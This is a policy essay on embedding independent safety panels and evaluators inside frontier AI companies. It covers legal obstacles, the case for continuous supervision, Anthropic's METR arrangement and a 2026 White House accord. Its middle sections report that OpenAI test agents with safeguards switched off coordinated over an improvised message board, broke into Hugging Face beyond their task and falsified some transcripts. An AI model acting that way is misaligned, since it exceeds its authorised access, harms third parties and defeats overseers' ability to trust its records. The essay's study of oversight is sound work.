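The main weakness of comply or explain is that a company can say it "takes safety seriously" and has "appropriate controls" without changing anything. In Britain, shareholders can object to such an explanation, but few people would see a private reply to a panel. A useful rule would require that a named executive respond to each piece of evidence and that the directors receive the exchange.

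Suppose the executive rejects the panel's advice, citing a monitoring test that the panel considers too easy. Members first take the dispute to the risk committee. If the directors side with the executive and the panel still sees a grave danger, it tells a regulator. The draft bill that Anthropic proposed would give evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department, and a panel's contract could set the same deadline.

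Escalating a problem to a regulator only informs it unless the regulator has powers to act. In the hypothetical regime of Mitch and colleagues, officials would begin with a corrective action plan, allowing perhaps 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones, with monthly meetings to check progress. If the company did not improve, it would face fines, suspension of some operations and public disclosure. Mitch and colleagues found that the real regimes they studied seldom punish anyone and mostly use penalties to encourage repairs.

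If no regulator can act, much of the pressure on the company comes from publication. The panel might report every year how many pieces of its advice the company had followed, partly followed or declined, and publish each piece after a delay, with secrets removed. Mitch and colleagues suggest an annual report on common weaknesses that leaves out the companies' names, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could probably guess them.

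The founding document should include the duty to publish, because governments can be as secretive as companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents about the administration's voluntary AI testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

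A refusal is more likely to be sincere if the panel has some support inside the company. Hadley and colleagues found that three of the eight review boards they studied had no decision-making power, while others could approve or reject a project. Interviewees attributed success largely to support from leaders and a good fit with existing procedures, and saw the conflict with profit as the greatest obstacle.

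### Secrecy and public records

No court has considered an embedded panel in an AI company, so how existing law would apply is partly a matter of judgement. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who reveals a company's confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime. The official loses their job and can be sentenced to a year in prison.

The words "without legal authority" leave it unclear whether an official at CAISSI may warn a colleague in another agency, and a cautious official would say nothing. The panel's founding law or contract should therefore list the offices that may receive a warning. The act applies to federal personnel, so it would not ordinarily cover a professor at a state university, who would have to sign a confidentiality agreement instead.

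Public records requests can also expose company secrets. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from federal agencies, and a member's notes could become agency records once they reach the agency's office. An exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The act doesn't cover Congress or state universities, though the universities fall under state laws that vary. The simplest precaution is to keep sensitive papers on the company's premises, but the panel would then lose its evidence if the company cut off access. Leaving a sealed copy with an independent custodian would prevent that loss.

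Britain's freedom of information law also protects commercial interests, but officials must usually weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. The European Union's treaties bind officials to professional secrecy even after they leave office, and the AI Act adds a duty to protect confidential information and trade secrets obtained under the Act.

Legal advice needs separate treatment because, in American courts, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to a government official risks losing the right to keep that advice from people who sue it. Congress removed this risk for banks that share documents with their supervisors. AI companies have no equally clear protection, so they would probably exclude panel members from meetings with lawyers. Executives might then invite a lawyer to every awkward meeting to keep the panel out.

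Employees who approach the panel have some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But many safety concerns involve nothing illegal, so an engineer who merely thinks a test was too easy would need permission from the company, which could give it in the panel's contract.

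### Conflicts of interest and inside information

Under American law, it is a crime for an executive branch employee to take part in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. The ban expressly covers giving advice. It also extends to the interests of an organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job, so a panel member who began such talks with the host company would have to step aside from its affairs. There are waivers, and exemptions for small holdings.

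A related statute generally forbids federal employees to accept a salary from anyone else for their government work. A developer therefore could not top up the pay of a panel member from CAISSI, even if private salaries were much higher. Temporary advisers, whom the law calls special government employees, are exempt from this ban but still subject to the rule on financial interests. Britain relies more heavily on civil service codes and disciplinary action to handle such conflicts.

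Panel members would also learn things that investors would pay to know. If a member learned in March that an unreleased model far outperformed its competitors, shares in the developer, its owner or a supplier might rise when the news came out in May. American securities law forbids people to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential, and tipping off a friend carries the same legal risk. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that members of Congress, their staff and executive branch employees have this duty for what they learn through their positions.

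EU and British market abuse rules also prohibit insider trading, and allow people to pass on inside information only in the normal course of their work or duties. A sensible panel contract would go further than any of these laws. It could bar members from owning shares in AI developers and their main suppliers, and require them to report their other investments. This would avoid arguments about whether a particular fact was important enough to move a price.

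### When advice becomes a public meeting

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to many groups that American agencies set up or use for advice. Such a committee needs a charter, a balanced membership and a federal official at its meetings. It must normally announce those meetings and open them to the public, although an agency can close a session that would reveal trade secrets.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act probably would not cover a panel that advises only a company, because the act concerns advice to the president and federal agencies. The act might apply if the panel's members jointly recommended how the Commerce Department should respond to a dangerous model. This would be awkward because the panel's main source of leverage is warning people outside the company.

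A panel could reduce the risk by including only full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, since the act exempts such groups, but it would then lose its members from state universities. Members could instead report to their home institutions as individuals, without a joint recommendation, because the government's rules generally exclude groups whose members give only individual advice. Congress could also exempt panels by statute, but it would then have to decide how much the public should learn about them.

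### Entering without an invitation

A company that invites a panel in has consented to its presence, so the constitutional difficulty starts only if the company withdraws its consent or a law imposes the panel. The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a specific violation, for instance by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan.

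The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. New York v. Burger (1987), which concerned a vehicle dismantler, set three conditions for inspecting these businesses without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to serve it, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to the exception and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard.

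Frontier AI would be hard to add to that list today because it has no long history of close regulation, and judges might doubt that a permanent presence was necessary when officials could ask for a warrant. A federal licensing system would strengthen the government's case, because a company that applied for a licence would know the conditions attached to it. The SAFE AI draft's embedded evaluators could raise the same question. A cautious drafter would let a company challenge a demand for access before a neutral official, and would penalise the company only if it lost and still refused access.

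The European Commission's competition inspectors can enter business premises under a Commission decision, though they may need help from national authorities and courts if the company resists. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them through software interfaces or other technical means, including source code. It does not provide for stationing officials with a company's engineers.

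British financial regulators can require a firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", usually an outside specialist, and can appoint that person themselves. The firm pays for the report. Parliament could adapt this arrangement for AI by letting a regulator choose a panel's specialists for a particular problem, without sending its own inspectors.

### One panel for several companies

A panel shared by several developers would need fewer experts than separate panels and could compare how each developer handles the same danger. It would also know the secrets of competing companies. American, EU and British competition law restrict agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and companies can reach such an agreement through an intermediary. If a panel member told one developer when another planned to release its model, both might adjust their plans. The risk is greatest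 with information about prices, release dates and purchases of computing power.

Developers who agreed through a panel to delay their models could break antitrust law, even if their intentions were good and every panel member thought the delay wise. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and a court could reject a similar defense from AI developers.

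The panel could lawfully give each company separate advice based on that company's own records, and each company could decide alone whether to follow it. Members could share general lessons after removing names, dates and commercial details. A common office with separate teams would be safer still, though it would save less. If governments wanted several developers to slow down together, they would do better to order it by law or grant explicit protection from competition claims. The US Defense Production Act gives participants in certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements a defence against such claims.

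## What would continuous dialogue add to reports, audits and tests?

Negotiating a panel's access and legal terms is worth the trouble only if its members would learn things that public bodies can't learn from reports, audits and tests. Supporters expect them to learn through continuous dialogue, meaning regular conversation with the company's staff instead of an exchange of documents at fixed dates. The argument rests on five claims:

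1. Serious risks arise between public releases of AI models.
2. Periodic reports leave out many of these risks.
3. People working inside the company would find out about them sooner.
4. Companies act on advice that they receive early.
5. Officials who learn on the job write better rules.

Events in 2026 provide good evidence for the claims about timing and reporting. There is much less evidence that companies act on early advice.

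### The case for continuous supervision

Michael Bennett has made the fullest case, in an essay that builds on Wills's work. Bennett calls the arrangement "dedicated continuous supervision". It combines the usual powers of supervisors with a constant flow of information and a team that studies each company closely. In 2014, for example, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working solely on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

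Much of a supervisor's work is routine. Supervisors read frequent reports, meet staff from the board down to specialists, and occasionally study one subject in depth. They mostly check whether the company manages its risks well, and leave the managing to the company. A bank supervisor might ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision, and an AI supervisor could ask the same about letting a new model work unattended overnight.

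Bennett argues that this approach suits frontier AI because a company can learn to satisfy a standard report or test while defeating its purpose. Doing so is harder when a supervisor may ask about anything. AI companies are also complex, and even their own researchers understand the technology poorly, so an occasional visitor would miss a lot. And because AI changes quickly, a company that was safe at one examination may be unsafe before the next.

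Such close attention is expensive, so it makes sense only where an accident would be very harmful and there are few firms to watch. Bennett believes frontier AI meets both conditions, with three to six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants.

Bennett finds the full arrangement only in nuclear power and finance, and concedes that these industries may have it partly for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear accidents. They also have agreed measures of risk, which frontier AI lacks. Bennett thinks this lack strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. But it would also make disputes harder to settle, because a supervisor who thought a model too dangerous could not cite an agreed measure to support that judgment.

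In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where supervision could achieve its goal, and where that goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. In a shorter summary of the paper, he adds that officials could build expertise and watch for early signs of danger without imposing rigid rules too soon, which matters because many of the worst risks are still speculative.

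Neither Wills nor Bennett proposes a panel that only advises. Wills would forbid companies to train the largest models unless they accepted supervision, and Bennett warns that supervisors who cannot threaten punishment may understand a disaster well but be unable to prevent it. Their reasons for expecting supervisors to learn more apply equally to an embedded panel, but their reasons for expecting companies to listen mostly don't apply if the panel can only advise.

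### Risks between releases

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company was testing the model's hacking ability and had switched off some safeguards to measure its full extent. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to communicate, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the test. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests frontier models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

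An evaluation shortly before release would never have covered this model. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on 9 July, after the incident had begun.

Several other cases arose during development that year. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, many of them to one another. California sued OpenAI in November and alleges that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That count doesn't show how many of the cases were serious. In late July, OpenAI (2026) said its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

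The period before release may also grow longer. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use some of their most capable systems internally without ever releasing them, partly to stay ahead of competitors. A rule that takes effect at public release would never apply to those systems.

### What periodic reports leave out

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law covers four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require physical harm to have already occurred. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured.

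Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) lists this duty in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, so a company that examines these risks less carefully has less to report.

European regulators were better informed in July, because OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that it was unclear whether the law required this. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits finished systems better than models, and the act may not cover a model that never reaches the European market. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds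 of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It eventually reported the German wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web.

Better laws could close many of these gaps without a panel. LawAI recommends that California require companies to report near misses and any case where a model gets around its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. The state would also gain the power to demand records and testimony. OpenAI itself has asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If California made these changes, supporters of panels could no longer cite examples like the July attack as evidence that reports fail.

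A company could still report only what it has recognised, and the people who write its reports may not know what their colleagues have seen. OpenAI had this problem in the weeks before the attack.

### Who knew what in 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to compare what its staff knew with what outsiders knew. The table's last column lists questions that a panel could reasonably have asked at the time.

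| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What outsiders knew | What a panel could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | No public information | Who else has heard about this, and could it happen in other training runs? |
| 27 June | Responders had traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | No public information | What would make you stop it? Has anyone seen agents do this before? |
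| 5–7 July | Responders had found that agents controlled an internal system. They rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed | The maker of the software knew about a flaw in it | Have the people who approved the restart spoken to everyone who saw the earlier activity? |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI had heard about an attack on Hugging Face and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | Hugging Face had announced an attack by AI agents from an unknown source | Could these be our agents? |
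| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | What else did the agents reach, and which authorities need to know? |
| 29 July–26 August | OpenAI was still investigating | METR's team visited three times, and both organisations published reports on 26 August | Is anyone independent looking at what happened in May? |

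Two groups of employees had seen signs of a message board before the system failed in early July. But the leaders who handled the failure did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A panel member who had heard about both sightings could have brought the groups together without knowing much about how the agents had done it. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

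Good questions are easy to write in hindsight. In early July the responders had reason to think they had fixed the problem, because they had removed exposed credentials and blocked the route they knew about. A few panel members in a large company might also have missed the sighting in May, which could have looked like another oddity in a training run. Their chances of catching it would have depended on routine arrangements, such as whether employees had to log such events and whether the panel could read the log.

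Dialogue would also have been too slow for part of the incident. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, so a weekly meeting could easily have come too late. Automated monitoring is better suited to events that unfold in days or hours, and OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A panel would have had its best chance to help in the six weeks between late May and early July, perhaps by asking why OpenAI monitored its customers' agents more closely than some of its own.

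In mid-July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew part of what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run entirely by AI agents, and OpenAI was running hacking tests with many agents at the time. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its tests until 20 July. A panel member might have asked about a connection on 16 July, although by then the agents had already done most of the damage at Hugging Face.

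### What METR gained by being there

METR's investigation shows more directly what outsiders can learn on a company's premises. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, though they had planned only one two-day visit. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back to clear these up and run more experiments. After they pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

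The extra visits corrected mistakes. For example, the investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a stage in a project, and on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. Someone reading a finished report off-site would have had little chance of catching that error. But the team arrived more than two weeks after the attack, so its experience is evidence that presence improves understanding, not that it gives early warning.

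OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. It asked METR to cover 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sightings in May, and it left out OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR therefore did not examine why the warning in May failed to reach the right people, the question that matters most to the case for a panel.

METR has since called for wider inquiries after such incidents. It wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder. A full inquiry might take months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A standing panel would be well placed to run the narrower inquiry because it would have agreed its access before the incident.

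A panel could also have learned things that OpenAI was not ready to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that, three days after the disclosure, other AI executives were demanding details and OpenAI promised a report once its review was complete. The full account came out about five weeks after the disclosure. Companies have some reason to wait, since early findings are often wrong, but they can share those findings in confidence with people who understand that the findings may change.

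### Would the company act on early advice?

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the agents' activity and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal system. A panel urging caution would have been arguing with confident experts who had work to finish.

OpenAI did make large sacrifices after the attack. It shut down all work with the family of models involved, stopped training the model mainly responsible, and restricted its research systems even though this slowed research. It is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt an evaluation. These changes could help a future panel, because its warnings would at least reach someone with a duty to decide. But they came after a public disaster, and a panel giving early advice would have to persuade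 a company that had not yet had one.

Wills points out that companies have a reason to be open and responsive with supervisors, because cooperation can earn lighter oversight. An advisory panel has no oversight powers, so it can't offer this incentive itself, although a regulator could take a company's record with its panel into account.

A panel's influence would depend largely on how much its advice disrupted the company's work. A panel could have asked for the team that saw the message board in May to brief the people approving the restart in July. That would have taken an hour, and a company would probably agree to it. Stopping hacking evaluations for a month would have delayed work that OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, and executives could reasonably have argued that the delay was itself risky. A panel may therefore do most of its good through small requests, made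 early enough that the company has little reason to refuse.

### Learning to write better rules

The mismatch between SB 53 and the July attack suggests that legislators had pictured a different kind of accident. They expected a loss of control to hurt people, and the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the model mainly responsible for the attack was above that threshold. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents, and these traits contributed to the attack. An official who had spent a year among people training such models might have warned legislators not to rely so heavily on training compute.

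Legislators can also learn from public disasters, which doesn't require desks or security clearances inside AI companies. California's governor has already ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers events like this one. Officials inside a company would have the advantage of learning from near misses, before another company was harmed.

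Wills also expects supervisors to spread good safety practices from one developer to another. To do this, officials need to see several companies. Bennett describes how bank supervisors began to compare the same issue across many banks after the 2008 financial crisis, because they had missed dangers that arose between banks when they studied each one separately. A panel that knows only one developer may assume that developer's habits are normal practice. Its members would also have to report what they learn back to a public body, as far as confidentiality allows.

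This claim is plausible, but no AI company has hosted officials this way for long enough to test it. The evidence has to come from banking and nuclear power, where supervisors have decades of experience.

### Does anyone need a desk in the building?

Bennett doubts that supervisors of AI companies would need to be on site permanently. Nuclear inspectors benefit from living close to the machinery, but financial supervisors can do almost everything remotely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, tends to station staff in large banks, while British regulators generally do not. Bennett expects AI supervision to resemble financial supervision, except when supervisors examine a model's inner workings. They should do that at the company, so that no copy of the model has to leave it.

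This weakens the case for physically embedding a panel in the company. If Bennett is right, a public body could get most of the benefit from a small team with accounts on the company's systems, permission to call any employee, and frequent meetings. Such a team would cost less to run and might find it easier to stay independent, since its members would not spend every day with the people they advise.

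The events of 2026 give some support to the opposite view. A remote team that dealt mainly with senior managers would not have learned about the message board in early July, because those managers did not know about it. Somebody who regularly sat with research teams might have heard about it. But a panel with offices on the executive floor would have done no better than the remote team, so which meetings a panel attends matters more than where its offices are.

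Supporters would therefore do better to insist on lasting access to records and research staff, and to leave open whether panel members should work on site full time. Members could start with a few days a week on site and see whether they learn anything there that they had not learned in other ways.

### The limits of talk

Dialogue gives a panel no power to stop anything, but its defenders can reply that legal powers often fail when investigators don't know what to ask for. California's attorney general could issue subpoenas, but according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI answered them with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether that description is fair. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that it was working on the problem and that "every major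 AI lab" faces it. An investigator who already knew which teams had seen the agents misbehave could have written a much more precise subpoena, and panel members might supply that knowledge if their terms allowed it.

Members also depend on what employees choose to show them. Banks forbid staff to discuss work on private messaging services so that supervisors can read their messages later, but Bennett notes that two people can still talk privately in a corridor. He answers that concealment does more harm to every other kind of oversight, and that a company caught hiding something can expect a far more intrusive investigation. Only the first point applies to an embedded panel, which would need an ally with legal powers to deter concealment.

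Even complete records can mislead. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A panel would face the same difficulty every week and would need help from employees who knew which records to trust.

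Continuous dialogue isn't possible with some developers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run or alter the model, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a supervisor then has no company to sit inside. A panel could advise the original developer before publication but would have little influence afterward.

A company can also present the conversation as evidence of good conduct. In the July statement that Fortune reported, OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review "along with external advisors", before any of those advisers had published a finding. The statement may have been accurate, but it could easily have reassured readers more than was justified. An embedded panel would make a company look even more respectable, because the panel's members would come from public bodies.

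Outsiders who want to be invited back may hesitate to object. METR acknowledged this pressure. Its investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from admitting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work.

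METR's report opens with a statement about redactions and explains what the investigators did not examine, which makes it hard to mistake for a general endorsement. A panel's contract could similarly require the company to link to a short statement, written by the panel alone, whenever it mentioned the panel in public. The statement would list what the members had seen, what the company had refused to show them, and which of their warnings it had not yet answered.

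## What can outsiders see inside AI companies today?

METR's investigators visited OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and left when their work was done. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team an office, laptops and access with no announced end date. Most other outsiders see far less. Government testers usually reach a model over a remote connection, regulators receive documents, and everyone else reads what the companies publish.

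### Desks and badges at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the plan on 12 September 2026 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for acting quickly: AI models were increasingly able to build their successors, and the industry had had a string of safety incidents, including some at Anthropic.

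The essay proposed that every frontier developer permanently admit independent evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards that limited the pace of development, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did.

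The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) mentions desks, access badges, and access to the company's training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and could tell the public what access they had not received. Reporting missing access is valuable because a company that refuses a request can then expect the public to hear about it.

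On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work of attacking models to find their weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture but said that pooled or government funding would be better.

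METR's team followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would therefore read the evidence and give the public their conclusions. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and had begun talking to Hugging Face.

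Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The US Federal Reserve once assigned more than twice as many people, 15 to 20, to each of the largest bank holding companies. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, commented that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

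Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the company's announcement. This encouragement may matter as much as the laptops, because an engineer who is unsure whether to talk to an outsider will probably stay quiet.

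Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customers' data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident inspectors in the largest banks. The daily routine may be similar, but a bank inspector works for a government agency and the bank cannot make the inspector leave, whereas METR is a non-profit that Anthropic invited in.

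### What METR could publish

On 5 November, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They came from what METR calls a "high-access" assessment, in which Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

The first of these, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR, an outside team with good access, thus disagreed publicly with Anthropic about something the company cared about, and Anthropic let the disagreement stand.

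Readers got much less help in judging who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that its investigators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

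The right to redact also looks broader than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in these posts, whereas the October terms allowed redactions in narrow categories. METR may have done the assessment under an earlier or separate agreement. If so, its later reports will better show how the October terms work in practice.

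Anthropic has a reasonable case for secrecy here. It says it admits evaluators partly to slow a race, and publishing how AI speeds up AI research could make that race faster. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. A summary of their judgement is therefore a weak substitute for the evidence.

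Including public bodies on an embedded panel could ease this problem. An official with the right clearance could read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from its competitors, form a second opinion and brief a minister or a legislative committee in private. At least one institution that answers to the public would then have seen the evidence, although the general public still would not.

### Have other companies followed?

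Ough reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support for Amodei's plan within hours. Both said they were willing to meet him and other developers. Ough also points out that such promises do not always last. In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and dissolved it within a year.

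Other developers had already let outsiders in for limited periods. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because all four shared some internal information with METR at the same time, it could make comparisons that a team inside one company cannot. But each assessment covered only one month, a short part of a model's development.

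*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) suggests why competitors might copy Anthropic's safety practices. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices had persuaded them. After a few recruits do so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

This mechanism rewards practices that outsiders can easily recognise. A job applicant will notice that a company has "embedded evaluators" but may not know whether they can read incident logs or publish criticism. A competitor could get much of the credit by giving evaluators office space but little access. Standards for access would make this harder, but Anthropic itself says that none exist yet.

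Amodei relies partly on imitation, but his November essay also lists embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. The others are required risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the pace of frontier development. He writes that the White House accord, signed two weeks after his September essay, advocated similar steps across the industry. The accord brings in outsiders, but the dates companies have since accepted are for hiring auditors, who may or may not stay inside the companies.

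### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: technical controls, an internal monitoring team, an independent audit and board review. It adds that federal legislation could follow.

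The accord has no legal force, though the phrase "morally binding" appeared in coverage of the signing. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord set no dates at first. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), started work in October with a 120-day time limit and told developers to report incidents. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the deadlines shown in the table, which are taken from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

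| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

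Auditors are due a month before the standards, so a newly hired auditor may have nothing to check the company against in January. The commitment is to internal standards, so each company will write its own. A company with modest standards could therefore pass its audit more easily than one with stricter standards.

The commitments leave most of the auditor's job undefined, including what an auditor may see, whether the findings become public, and what happens if the company rejects them. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board review is an even weaker commitment, because companies have only agreed to aim for a meeting. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding even with its new dates.

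Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper doubt about audits of this kind, arguing that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Auditors need claims to verify, but AI companies rarely make structured, standard, falsifiable claims about safety. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on the tests.

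If Cotra is right, an auditor today can confirm that a monitoring team exists and that the company has written its standards, but will find it much harder to say whether the models are safe. An advisory panel would face the same scientific problem, but a member could tell the company that its test is easy to game and suggest a better one, without having to certify anything.

The accord creates a channel between government and the developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the SI Force. Its three vice chairs and the director of the White House science office met with company leaders in December. But company leaders may not know what their own research teams have seen, as was the case at OpenAI in early July.

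### Government testers

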